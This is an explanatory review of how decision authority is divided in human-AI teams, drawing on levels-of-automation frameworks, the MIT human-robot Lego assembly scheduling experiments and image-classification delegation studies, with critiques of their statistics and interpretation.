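# Who decides in human-AI teams, and how perceived control and fairness affect performance

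## What it means to hold decision authority in a human-AI team

A human-AI team is a group of at least one person and at least one machine that depend on each other's work to reach a common goal. The machine member, or AI teammate, may be a robot, a scheduling program, a classifier that sorts cases, or an agent built on a language model. Decision authority is the recognised right to make a given decision for the team, regardless of who carries it out. Engineers have asked how to divide that right between people and machines since at least the 1970s, while psychologists have asked how the division affects the people who work under it.

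When a worker, a mobile robot and a scheduling program prepare a warehouse order together, someone has to decide which items the robot fetches and which the worker fetches. This is task allocation. Someone, possibly a different team member, also has to decide the order of the work, since heavy boxes go at the bottom of the pallet. This is sequencing. If an item's carton is dented, either the worker or the robot's camera software determines whether it can ship. If the worker's wrists start to hurt halfway through the shift, the worker may be allowed to change the plan, or only to request a change. And if the robot stalls in an aisle with a full load, someone must decide that the worker will steer it by hand, and later that the robot can resume the task.

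Either the program or the worker could make these decisions, even if the robot carries exactly the same boxes. The program could issue a plan that the worker must follow, or the worker could write the plan and use the program only to estimate how long it will take.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

Ability means having the skill and the means, including time and information, to do something well. The scheduling program may be able to compute a better plan than the worker can but have no right to impose it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, mentions a critic that may identify a problem in the work without having the authority to stop it. It is at least as troublesome to have the right without the ability, like a supervisor who may overrule the robot but works two floors up and hears of the trouble a minute late. An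 override therefore requires both the right to replace a machine's decision with one's own and a practical way to do so in time.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. For example, developers could require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action, or give a weak one the authority to run unattended on a simple, well-bounded job.

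Doing the work is a different matter again. The robot that fetches a box has permission to fetch it, but this says little about what else it may do. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, separate four kinds of authority that an actor may hold:

- authority to execute a defined task (the robot fetches the box);
- authority to decompose a task into parts (it splits the load into two trips);
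- authority to initiate a task without an outside trigger (it starts restocking a shelf that has run low);
- authority to reconfigure the collaboration (it calls in a second robot, or changes who checks the cartons).

In the scheme proposed by Hasan and colleagues, a "delegated executor" has only the authority to execute, within set limits. An agent's authority depends on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, so the same robot may have more of it in the stockroom than beside the loading dock. Hasan and colleagues illustrated the scheme on one tool for analysing software requirements and did not test it on working teams, so it offers a vocabulary rather than a finding. The vocabulary is still useful because a phrase like "the robot is autonomous" does not specify which of the four kinds of authority the speaker means.

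Responsibility means having a duty to see that something goes well and being answerable if it does not. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, a review of the field by Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), points out that an AI teammate, unlike a human one, cannot be entirely responsible for decisions or actions. No design choice removes this difference, so a team can shift more authority than responsibility to an AI.

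Writers use the word delegation in a narrow and a broad sense. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to AI agents fails, defines it as the transfer of authority to execute a task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also include the transfer of responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles and boundaries. If Lou and colleagues are right, nobody can complete that broader transfer to a machine, and some of the responsibility stays with whoever passed the task on or with the people who built the system. The narrow sense is more convenient for reading experiments. In that sense, a party delegates when it passes a single case or task to another team member and has the right to do so.

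A sensible arrangement keeps authority, ability and responsibility in proportion. People should have authority only over what they are able to handle, and should answer only for what they had the authority to influence. If a program fixes the plan, the worker must follow it, and the manager blames the worker when the truck leaves late, the worker can reasonably complain. The complaint sounds like it is about blame, but it is about the worker's lack of authority over the plan.

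A person who has authority on paper may not have it in practice. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a framework for designing workplaces around AI, borrows a distinction between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, the effective power to do so. One question it raises is whether the worker who does the task can act on the AI's output or whether that output goes to a supervisor who holds the formal right. In the warehouse team, a worker who is allowed to change the program's plan, but has ten seconds to look at it and no view of the remaining orders, will probably accept it nearly every time. Rank can have a similar effect. In aviation, an "authority gradient" is a difference in standing large enough to impede communication. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, which may fail to challenge a bad instruction if they have a strong bias towards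 following instructions.

### Planning, routing and handover

A team can assign different decisions to different members. The program may plan the shift, while the worker makes the final decision about damaged cartons and the robot's safety software decides when to stop. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) applies a taxonomy from team psychology in which leadership may sit with a manager outside the team, with one designated member, with several members in turn, or with several at once. A team whose leadership rotates also needs a rule about who may change the roles, because the power to change them is part of decision authority.

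Researchers have mostly studied teams in which the AI advises and a person decides. Hughes and Habli classified 54 experimental studies of human-AI teams and found that people had a managing role in 20 and an advising role in 4, while AI teammates had a managing role in 2 and an advising role in 32. Their search covered only papers that use the phrase "human-AI team", which leaves out work published under other names, such as human-robot teaming. Still, an experiment in which a person receives advice and makes the final decision in every condition cannot show what happens when decision authority shifts.

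The experiments that do move it concern, for the most part, one of the following rights.

*Planning the team's work* is the right to decide who does what, and often in what order, for the whole job. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, treats the authority to assign and schedule other actors' work as a separate form of authority, and the one that most influences how a system behaves. A plan affects every member of the team, including those who had no part in making it.

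*Routing single cases* is the right to delegate, exercised one case at a time. A person may go through a stack of images and pass some to a classifier, or the classifier may label the images it can sort reliably and pass the rest to the person. Tomašev and colleagues stress that people and AI can each delegate to the other, and that software in ride-hailing and logistics already allocates tasks to human workers. Each routing decision commits the team to very little, since the next case can be routed differently, but a team may make hundreds of these decisions in a day.

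*Triggering handovers* is the right to decide when control of a running task passes between human and machine. Research on adaptive automation, which switches on and off during a task, calls this right "invocation authority." *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes it as something that can be held by a human operator, by a computer, or by both through mutual suggestions and approvals. The particular risk during a handover is that neither is in control of the load, which happens if the worker believes the robot is steering after its software has released control.

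### From "human decides" to "machine decides"

Decision authority is usually described on a scale that came from research on underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how operators remotely control these vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. Adding a computer to the vehicle let the operator supervise a partly autonomous system instead of commanding each movement. Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels of dividing decisions between the human and the computer. At the lowest level, the human makes and implements every decision. Further up, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves. At a higher level, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At the tenth level, it acts alone and informs the human only if it decides to.

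A single number proved too coarse to describe the automation of a whole system. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each class can have its own level of automation. The warehouse program might gather all the stock data and do all the calculation without help but only propose a plan, which puts it high on analysis and low on decision. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it, and can impose new coordination demands on the operator, so a machine that plans well may still make the human part of the job worse.

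Later scales followed the same pattern. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces them from undersea vehicles through the standard levels of driving automation to the levels now used for AI agents. It adopts the five levels from Feng and colleagues, which are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant may have no way to take control directly and can only pause the agent, comment or request changes. The user can therefore lose the ability to take over in the middle of the scale, well before the agent does the task alone.

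Three positions are usually enough to compare experiments: the human decides, the human and the machine share the decision, or the machine decides. Here is what each position looks like in the warehouse for each of the rights.

| Right | Human decides | Shared | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the team's work | The worker assigns every item | The program drafts a plan and the worker may change it | The program assigns every item and the worker follows |
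| Routing single cases | The worker chooses which cartons the camera software judges | The software proposes who should judge a carton and the worker confirms | The software judges the clear cases and passes the rest to the worker |
| Triggering handovers | The worker switches the robot to manual steering and back | Either side proposes a switch and the other approves | The robot's software makes the switch when its sensors detect trouble |

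In the middle column, "shared" may mean either that the worker can veto a finished plan or that the worker assigns some tasks and the program assigns the others. Two experiments on shared authority may therefore have tested different arrangements, and a person may feel quite differently about the two.

Giving the human final authority over the automation is not always the safe choice, although designers often treat it as a principle. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, argue that whether this principle is right depends on the context, and they use probability theory to make a case for letting the machine initiate a transfer of authority. The clearest example is an emergency that leaves a person no time to react. Apart from legal duties of human oversight, then, who should hold a decision right is a practical question about how each option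 affects the team.

### What a change of authority might affect

Researchers judge how well a team did in several ways. Speed is how long the team takes to do the job, and accuracy is the share of its decisions or products that are correct. Fatigue is how tired people are afterwards, usually by their own rating, though some studies ask about mental effort or workload instead. Satisfaction may refer to the result or to how the team reached it. Another measure is people's willingness to work together again, which may matter more than a few minutes saved to an employer who has just bought a robot. Studies of robots also measure team fluency, which is how smoothly the members work together, using completion time, idle time or questionnaires.

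*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) names two things to maximise, the team's efficiency and people's desire to work with the robot. They should be kept separate because a gain in one does not guarantee a gain in the other. A plan that removes all waiting time gets the order out sooner but also removes the worker's pauses, which leaves the worker more tired. Planning takes effort, and a worker who does it may be slower and more fatigued but still more satisfied. A program can give the robot the interesting tasks because the robot does them faster. People can also be content with an arrangement that produces errors they never hear about. A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, which is long enough to measure speed but may be too short for resentment to affect the work.

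Perceived control is how much influence a person feels over decisions and over their own work. Studies also measure it as autonomy, or as process control when they examine how a decision was made. Perceived control can be lower or higher than actual authority. A worker with ten seconds to review a plan has a formal right but may feel no control, while someone may feel in control without realizing that their suggestions have no effect on the program's decisions. Perceived fairness is how fair a person judges an arrangement to be. Distributive fairness concerns the shares, such as whether one worker got all the heavy boxes, and procedural fairness concerns how the decision was made, such as whether anyone asked about that worker's sore wrists. A worker may find an equal split unfair because a program imposed it, or accept an unequal one after having a say in it.

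One proposed explanation of why authority matters is that who holds it changes how much control people feel and how fair they find the arrangement. These perceptions then change people's satisfaction and the effort they put in, which change how well the team performs. In this proposal, perceived control and perceived fairness are mediators, which are variables through which a cause has some or all of its effect on an outcome.

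This is plausible, but each link could fail separately, and there is an obvious alternative explanation. Giving the program the right to plan also changes the plan, so the team may finish sooner because the program schedules better than the worker does, regardless of how the worker feels. That would be a direct effect of authority on performance rather than an indirect effect through the mediators, and separating the two requires a statistical model, not just a comparison of averages. The order of events may also be reversed, since people may feel more in control because they see the work going well.

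Most research on dividing work between people and machines was not designed to settle this question. In *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, Begum and Aqlan (2025) selected 149 papers and examined 17 of them closely. They describe a literature that comes largely from computer science and control engineering and puts technical questions ahead of human ones. They leave it to future research to identify the mechanisms that link a team's inputs to its outputs.

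## Who plans the team's work: the MIT assembly experiments

In two experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), researchers varied who allocated the tasks when a person and a teammate assembled a Lego model together. The teammate was a robot in the first experiment, which Gombolay and colleagues reported in 2014 with 24 participants. In 2015, Gombolay and colleagues published it again alongside a second experiment, in which another 24 people did the same job with a human colleague in the robot's place. The researchers wanted to know how much say over the plan a worker needs to stay satisfied, and how much that say slows the team. Participants preferred to let the robot allocate everything, although the researchers had expected them to be happiest with a compromise.

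### The job and the three arrangements

Each team consisted of the participant, a co-leader and an assistant. In the first experiment, the co-leader was a PR2, a wheeled research robot. One of the experimenters played the assistant in every session, worked at a nearly constant speed and did not help with the planning.

The parts for the model came in eight kits. To fetch a kit, a team member went to an inspection station, checked that no parts were missing and carried the kit to the build area. Someone then had to put the parts together, so the job had 16 subtasks, eight fetches and eight builds. The participant and the assistant could do both, but the robot could only fetch. The robot took two minutes to fetch each kit, much longer than most people would, and the experimenters told participants that this was because it was doing an extra check.

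Several rules complicated the planning. The team had two fetching stations and two building stations, and only one member could use each station at a time. All three members could fetch, so they had to take turns. The team had to finish building a kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. For one pair of kits, the team had to finish the first before anyone could fetch the second.

Participants began with a training round, in which they fetched and built all eight kits while the experimenters timed them. They then did the whole job three times, once under each of these arrangements:

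- *Manual*: the participant wrote down who would do each of the 16 subtasks.
- *Semi-autonomous*: the participant chose only their own subtasks, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant.
- *Autonomous*: the robot allocated everything.

Four participants went through each of the six possible orders, so that practice would not favour any arrangement.

The robot sequenced the work in all three arrangements, and each person received a text message when it was time to start the next subtask. Even participants with the most authority followed an order they had not chosen. The "manual" arrangement was therefore a form of shared planning, so the experiments cannot show how people react to gaining or losing control of the entire plan.

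### How the robot made its plan

The plans came from Tercio, a factory scheduling program that Gombolay, Wilcox and Shah (2013) introduced in *Fast Scheduling of Multi-Robot Teams with Temporospatial Constraints*. Finding the best schedule under strict time limits is extremely slow for large jobs because the number of possible orders grows very rapidly with the number of tasks. Tercio's four-step method saves time by treating the assignment and ordering of tasks as separate problems and by searching for a good schedule instead of the best one.

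1. **Allocate.** The program receives the list of subtasks, the rules, and the time each team member is expected to need for each subtask. It then looks for an allocation that spreads the work evenly. If C(a, j) is the time that member a needs for subtask j, and A(a, j) is 1 when a gets that subtask and 0 otherwise, then the load on member a is the sum of C(a, j) × A(a, j) over all subtasks. The program chooses the allocation that makes the largest load as small as possible.
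2. **Sequence.** The program simulates the job on a clock. At each moment it lists the subtasks that someone could start.
3. **Check.** Before it commits to starting a subtask at that moment, it tests whether the team could still meet every deadline and station rule afterwards. If the test cannot guarantee this, the program moves on to the next subtask on the list.
4. **Repeat.** If the finished schedule takes too long, the program rules out that allocation and returns to the first step for the next best one. In the Lego experiments it ran 25 rounds and kept the best schedule.

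Suppose that, in the first step, one allocation gives the three members 350, 400 and 480 seconds of work, and another gives them 400, 410 and 420. Both total 1,230 seconds, but Tercio would choose the second because its busiest member has less to do. Gombolay and colleagues give another version of this rule, which makes the smallest load as large as possible. The two versions often lead to the same allocation, but not always.

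The second and third steps work together. *Fast Scheduling of Robot Teams Performing Tasks with Temporospatial Constraints* (Gombolay, Wilcox and Shah, 2018) describes an improved version of Tercio that considers the subtask with the earliest deadline first. Suppose two fetched kits are waiting for a builder and the assistant is free. Sending the assistant to fetch a third kit might leave one of the two unbuilt after ten minutes, so the program would postpone the fetch and have the assistant build.

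The resulting plan sets an order of work with flexible time windows, so people can work somewhat faster or slower than expected without requiring a new plan. The experimenters allowed for participants to work up to 25% faster than in training, since people improve with practice and would otherwise have had to wait.

In the manual arrangement, the participant's list replaced the first step. In the semi-autonomous one, the program kept the participant's choices fixed and searched through ways to divide the remaining subtasks between the robot and the assistant.

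Tercio's schedules usually take at most about 10% longer than the best possible ones. The 2013 version could schedule 10 workers and 500 tasks in under 20 seconds on average, so a job with 16 subtasks was easy for it. Tercio was built for this kind of scheduling, which the participants were doing by hand for the first time.

### Where the time went

Gombolay and colleagues measured how long the planning took and how long the assembly took. These are the averages for teams with the robot, in seconds, with the totals added:

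| | Manual | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 315 | 108 | 30 |
| Assembly | 582 | 564 | 520 |
| Total | 897 | 672 | 550 |

The manual arrangement took 347 seconds longer than the autonomous one. Planning accounts for 285 of those seconds (about 82%), and slower assembly for the other 62.

How much this matters depends on how often a team has to plan. If a team used one plan to build the model ten times, at the same speed each time, the ten builds would take 6,135 seconds under the manual arrangement and 5,230 under the autonomous one. Planning would then account for only 31% of the gap. A factory that has to replan whenever a part arrives late would spend the planning time again with each delay.

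Each participant allocated work for the whole team only once, and Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that people might have become faster with practice. Even if practice had halved the manual planning time, the total would have been about 740 seconds, well above the robot's 550. The measurements also slightly favored the participants by leaving out the time the experimenter spent entering each participant's choices into the program.

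The difference in assembly time is less certain. Times varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 115 seconds in the manual arrangement and 61 in the autonomous one. Gombolay and colleagues report p-values of 0.01 and 0.02 for the autonomous arrangement against the other two. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the arrangement had no effect. These figures match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.03 and 0.04. Practice also had about as much effect as authority did, since the average time fell from 585 seconds in the first trial to 519 in the third. Balancing the order of the arrangements offsets the practice effect on average, but it does not make the estimate of a small difference more precise.

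The robot clearly saved planning time and probably saved some assembly time. The experiments provide less evidence about other kinds of performance. Gombolay and colleagues did not report building errors, and they did not ask participants how tired they were or how much mental effort the work took.

### What participants preferred

After each trial, participants rated their agreement with 21 statements about the robot and the team. At the end, they rated how much they would want to work with the robot again under each arrangement. Gombolay and colleagues had predicted that partial control would rank highest. In their formal hypothesis they ranked having no control lowest, but in their explanation of it they called complete control "least desirable."

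Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it allocated all the tasks, less willing if they shared the allocation with it, and least willing if they allocated them all themselves. Each difference was statistically significant, so the preference is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. However, it could be mild or strong, because the papers give p-values without the average ratings or the number of people who preferred each arrangement.

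The ratings after each trial are harder to interpret, because the two papers analyse the same 24 people but report different p-values. In 2014, Gombolay and colleagues found that ratings on two statements favoured the autonomous arrangement over the semi-autonomous one after correction for multiple comparisons. In 2015, they reported seven. The two that appear in both papers are "I was satisfied by the team's performance" and a statement that the team had worked in the least time possible. Results for the more personal statements, such as whether the participant and the robot understood each other, were less consistent between the papers.

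Participants also explained their preferences. One called planning for three team members "a headache" and thought the robot had done a much better job. Another liked that the robot's plan could not reflect a team leader's ego. A third never felt they were waiting around when the robot made the schedule.

A minority disagreed, some of them strongly. "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers," one wrote. Another predicted that workers would resent taking orders from a robot, and that their lost motivation would cancel out any time saved. A single session could not test that prediction. Others wanted to pick the tasks they enjoyed more, even if the job took slightly longer.

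Some participants suggested letting the robot assign the tasks but allowing a person who became bored or overwhelmed to override it. The experiment did not include this arrangement. It would have kept most of the time savings, and it might have satisfied some of the people who objected, since they could still have changed the robot's plan.

### How people used their authority

Participants who could choose their own tasks gave themselves more work than the robot gave them. Gombolay and Shah (2014), in *Challenges in Collaborative Scheduling of Human-Robot Teams*, report that participants assigned themselves an average of 401 seconds of work in the manual arrangement and 399 in the semi-autonomous one, while the robot assigned them 352. This may partly explain why assembly was slower, since a team has to wait for its busiest member.

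Gombolay and Shah suggest three possible reasons: participants may not have trusted their teammates to do the work well, may have been trying to be generous, or may have wanted to make sure they had an important role. In the 2015 paper, Gombolay and colleagues add the planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take and overestimate how long other people's will. This explanation is a little awkward because participants had a list of expected times for every team member, including themselves. A simpler possibility is that they saw a robot taking two minutes to fetch a kit and decided to do it themselves.

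The amount of authority also seemed to affect what kind of work people chose. In the 2014 analysis, participants who controlled only their own tasks more often kept their work separate from the team's, for instance by fetching the kits they would build. Those who allocated everything were more willing to depend on someone else to fetch kits. Participants with partial control may have avoided relying on teammates because they didn't know who would fetch a kit or when. The finding came from a search through the data after the experiment (p = 0.043), so it is only suggestive. If it holds up, one drawback of sharing authority is that it encourages people to plan around their teammates.

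Gombolay and colleagues also concluded that participants tended to monopolise the robot's time by having it fetch for them, but the evidence for this is unclear. The paper compares 6 of 24 trials with 20 of 24 in which the robot fetched more often for the assistant, but it gives the lower number for the autonomous arrangement. Read literally, that would mean participants sent the robot to help the assistant more often than the program did.

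### A person in the robot's place

To test whether people simply dislike planning and would hand it to any competent colleague, Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a human co-leader who, like the robot, could only fetch kits and took two minutes for each. In the autonomous and semi-autonomous arrangements, this person pretended to work out a schedule with pen and paper. An experimenter then discarded it and ran Tercio, so participants received the same kind of plan as before but believed a person had made it.

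The timing followed the same pattern, with planning taking 220 seconds in the manual arrangement, 106 in the semi-autonomous one and 30 in the autonomous one. Authority also affected assembly time, and the researchers found no sign that the effect depended on whether the co-leader was a robot or a person.

The effects on satisfaction mostly disappeared. The three arrangements differed significantly on only two statements, the same ones about satisfaction with the team's performance and finishing in the least time possible. The autonomous arrangement scored highest on both, and the semi-autonomous one scored lowest, although it was faster than the manual one. Participants' willingness to work with the co-leader again did not differ significantly between the arrangements.

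The tendency to take on extra work also disappeared overall. In the semi-autonomous arrangement, people with a human co-leader gave themselves about 11% less work than the program would have given them, while people with the robot gave themselves about 12% more. They may have been less willing to rely on the robot, which would fit with participants feeling that the human co-leader liked, understood and appreciated them more than the robot did.

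Gombolay and colleagues concluded from this comparison that authority over the plan improves people's opinion of a robot more than their opinion of a person. This may be true, but their statistical test has two serious problems.

For each statement, the researchers took every participant's highest and lowest rating across the three arrangements. They then paired each of the 24 people who had worked with the robot with each of the 24 who had worked with a person, making 576 pairs, and checked whether one person's range of ratings extended beyond the other's. They ran a chi-squared test on the counts. That test assumes independent observations, but every participant appears in 24 pairs. If one person in the robot group used both ends of the rating scale, their range could extend beyond the other person's in nearly all 24. The test treats the opinions of 48 people as hundreds of separate observations,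 so its p-values are much too small. The Mann-Whitney test, which the same paper uses elsewhere, also compares people in pairs but accounts for the number of people.

The other problem is that a range doesn't show which arrangement a participant preferred. A participant who loved the robot's planning and hated doing it themselves would have a wide range of ratings, and so would one who felt the opposite. At best, the comparison shows that opinions of the robot varied more from one arrangement to another. It does not show that greater authority improved them.

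Without that test, we know only that one experiment found a clear preference and the other did not. This is weak evidence that people respond differently to robots and humans, because with 24 people in each group, one experiment could detect a preference and the other could miss it even if the true preferences were similar.

### Authority, speed or effort?

When the robot took over the allocation, participants lost the right to decide who did what, but their team became faster and they no longer had to spend about five minutes on a difficult planning problem. Participants who preferred this arrangement may have valued the speed or the relief from planning more than the authority they lost, or they may not have cared about authority at all. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

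Gombolay and colleagues suggest that team fluency may influence satisfaction more than a person's own authority does, and that people would rather belong to an efficient team than help plan a slower one. The two statements that gave the most consistent results support this, since both are about how well the team performed. But the instructions may have encouraged this preference. The experimenters told participants to minimise the total time spent on planning and assembly, which made speed the standard of success. People asked to do careful or enjoyable work might have judged the arrangements differently.

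Other results fit the speed explanation less well. The researchers expected people to be more satisfied when they spent less time idle, but the correlation between idle time and preference was 0.125 and not significant. With the human co-leader, the autonomous arrangement saved about as much time in absolute terms compared with sharing the planning, but people did not clearly prefer it. Those participants also rated the semi-autonomous arrangement lowest for speed, although it was not the slowest.

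People's sense of how fast their team works may therefore depend on more than its actual speed. The same group found further evidence of this in later experiments, reported in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017). Participants' views on whether the team had worked as quickly as possible varied even when every schedule was the same length. People could be rating a team as fast partly because they like the arrangement, rather than liking the arrangement because the team seems fast.

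Relief from planning is another plausible explanation, and several comments mention it. But the human co-leader also relieved participants of planning, and this produced no clear preference. The two experiments can be reconciled if planning changed how participants saw the robot. In the manual arrangement, it was a slow machine for carrying boxes, while in the autonomous arrangement it solved a problem that participants found hard. Gombolay and colleagues similarly suggest that the robot may have come across as a tool in the first case and a supervisor in the second. Planning would change participants' view of a human co-leader less, because people already assume that a person can plan.

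People can have authority over task allocation with less effort than this. Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, built a system in which the person starts on whichever task they like and the robot works around them. A camera tracks which objects the person is handling, and the robot picks the available task with the lowest score, which depends partly on what the person has asked for. If the person says they want the robot to do a task, a language model divides that task's score by 100. If they want to keep the task, the model multiplies its score by 100. In an experiment with 14 people, this did not increase perceived workload. The person keeps a good deal of authority without writing a plan, so the burden in the MIT experiment came from how participants had to exercise their authority rather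 than from having it.

The MIT experiments also did not test the proposal that authority works through perceived control and perceived fairness. Participants rated whether the robot appreciated and respected them, but not how much control they felt they had or whether the division of work was fair. They may have felt less in control under the autonomous arrangement and disliked that, but preferred the arrangement anyway for its other advantages. Or they may have felt no loss of control, since the robot sequenced the work in every arrangement. To separate authority from speed, researchers would have to change who decides while keeping the team equally fast. In a later study, Tausch and Kluge found the opposite preference, with people more satisfied when they allocated the tasks themselves.

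### From the laboratory to the factory

Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that their participants bore little resemblance to factory workers. They were students and young professionals with no reason to worry that a robot would take their job. Each worked with the robot for a single 90-minute session, while a factory worker might do so every day for years. Over that time, people may develop strong preferences for certain tasks, and having no say could bother them more. The researchers call for a study of manufacturing workers and a long-term study.

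Despite these limits, the researchers recommended that designers give robots "as much autonomy as possible" to coordinate a team. MIT News' *Want a happy worker?* went further and told readers that workers prefer robots to have control, although the study had recruited its participants by email and with fliers around a university campus.

The participants were also beginners at planning and had no useful knowledge that the program lacked. Experienced workers often have such knowledge. Gombolay and colleagues (2014) mention a study of aircraft carrier flight decks in which veteran operators using rules of thumb made better plans than optimisation algorithms. A warehouse worker may know that a certain shelf is hard to reach or that a colleague's back is sore, and a program can take this into account only if someone has entered the information. The case for giving the program authority is strongest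 when the job is well defined, the measurements are accurate and the team mainly needs to be fast, as in the Lego experiment.

Letting the robot plan the work may also have a drawback that timings and satisfaction ratings would not capture. In their 2017 experiments, Gombolay and colleagues found that people were less aware of what their teammates were doing when the robot had more autonomy over the schedule. This does little harm while the robot is working properly, but if it fails halfway through a job, the person who takes over will know less about what everyone was doing.

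## Who routes each case: delegation by people and by AI

The plans in the MIT experiments assigned the tasks before the work started. When cases arrive one at a time, a team can decide for each one whether the person or the AI should handle it. Researchers have mostly studied this routing with image labelling, because a person and a classifier can each do the whole job alone and every answer is easy to check. In these studies, performance usually means accuracy rather than speed.

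### The rule for delegating a case

The ideal rule is to send each case to whichever member is more likely to get it right. Let h(i) be the person's chance of being right on case i, and a(i) the AI's chance. Under this rule, the team's expected accuracy is the average, over all cases, of the larger of h(i) and a(i). This is never lower than either member's accuracy alone. It is higher than both if each member is the better choice for at least one case, so a member who is worse overall can still improve the team. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana explain "learning to defer", the branch of machine learning that builds models to pass cases to a human expert.

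For each of the four cartons in this invented example, either the worker or the camera software must judge whether it is fit to ship.

| Carton | AI's chance of being right | Worker's chance of being right | Worker's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain box | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Small puncture | 95% | 60% | 98% |
| 3. Unusual wrapping | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| 4. Wet label | 70% | 80% | 80% |

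Alone, the AI would average 80% and the worker 77.5%. If the AI took cartons 1 and 2 and the worker took 3 and 4, the team would average 90%.

Now suppose the worker decides who takes each carton and knows the AI's chances exactly, but misjudges their own. The worker keeps carton 2 because they overlook small punctures, and hands carton 3 to the AI because the wrapping looks confusing. The team's average falls to about 74%, worse than either member alone. The worker delegated two cartons, the same number the ideal rule requires, so counting delegations does not show whether someone delegates well.

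Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, suggest a simpler rule that requires no knowledge of the partner's ability. Under this rule, people handle the cases they are certain about and delegate the rest. Delegating a case they are sure to get wrong cannot reduce accuracy, however bad the partner is. But the rule also has them delegate cases they might get right, and someone with a 60% chance of being right loses accuracy by delegating to a partner with a 50% chance.

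### People delegating to an AI, and an AI delegating to people

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Fügener and colleagues tested whether people or AI delegate better. They recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant labelled the same 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten possible labels for each, and earned five cents per correct answer. The AI was a version of GoogLeNet, an image classifier that gives each possible label a score, an estimate of the chance that the label is correct.

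One group of 149 people worked alone. Another 154 knew the AI's overall accuracy and could press a button to delegate any image to it. They did not see its answer but were paid if it was right. In the reverse arrangement, the AI delegated an image to a person whenever its best score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of the people who worked alone.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
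| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Upper limit, if perfect routing sent every image to a member who would label it correctly | 89.9% |

Human-AI teams beat the AI alone only when the AI chose which cases to delegate. Giving people the option to delegate raised their accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and they still scored significantly below the AI. They would have scored 77% by delegating all 100 cases to it.

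Only three of the AI's 146 human partners would have brought the team below the AI's own accuracy. Any cutoff from 0.65 to 0.81 gave the team more than 84% accuracy, so the exact value mattered little. In a later experiment, the researchers lowered the image resolution, which reduced the AI's accuracy to 54%. People working alone averaged 48%. The lower resolution was probably not the main reason, since participants recruited at about the same time also did poorly with the original images. Delegation by the AI could still raise the team's accuracy to about 63%.

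However, the AI never sent anyone an image. Its 146 partners labelled all 100 images without knowing about any delegation, and the researchers worked out afterwards which of their answers the team would have used. The 87% is good evidence that the AI chose the right images to pass on. But applying that figure to real delegation means assuming that people would work equally well if they knew an AI was choosing their cases, which this experiment did not test.

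People delegated more poorly when the images were difficult. Among the 59 easier images, which at least 70% of people working alone got right, participants delegated the harder ones more often, as they should. Among the other 41, difficulty had no detectable effect on how often they delegated.

A second experiment, with 453 people, examined whether participants lacked a good rule or did not want to use the AI. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group could delegate as before, another was advised to delegate any image they rated below 4, and for a third group the software delegated those images automatically. Advice raised the share of delegated images from 13% to 34%, so people were willing to use the AI. Accuracy rose much less, from 74.8% to 76.7% with advice and 77.5% with automatic delegation. Neither group did significantly better than the AI alone.

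Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked metaknowledge, or knowledge of what one knows. This explanation fits the comparison between the two directions of delegation, because each side was given only the other's average accuracy. The AI delegated better because its scores were a better guide to its own mistakes. People's certainty was still informative. When people in the first group kept an image, they were right 43% of the time if they had rated their certainty 1 and 87% if they had rated it 4. But among the difficult images, people were on average about as certain of the ones most people got wrong as of the ones many got right.

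People in the enforced group also reported higher certainty than the difficulty of the images would predict. The researchers suggest that some may have exaggerated their certainty to stop the software from taking images away from them. If so, they regained some of the control over delegation they had lost, but made their ratings less useful.

### Helping people delegate better

People who misjudge their own accuracy might delegate better if they saw their results. Fügener and colleagues tested this with 289 people, about half of whom saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image. The feedback changed neither how much they delegated (about 12% of images in both groups) nor how accurate they were (54.4% with feedback and 53.4% without). This is a weak test, though, because accuracy was about 20 points lower than in the earlier experiments with the same images, which suggests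 that many participants paid little attention to the images or the feedback.

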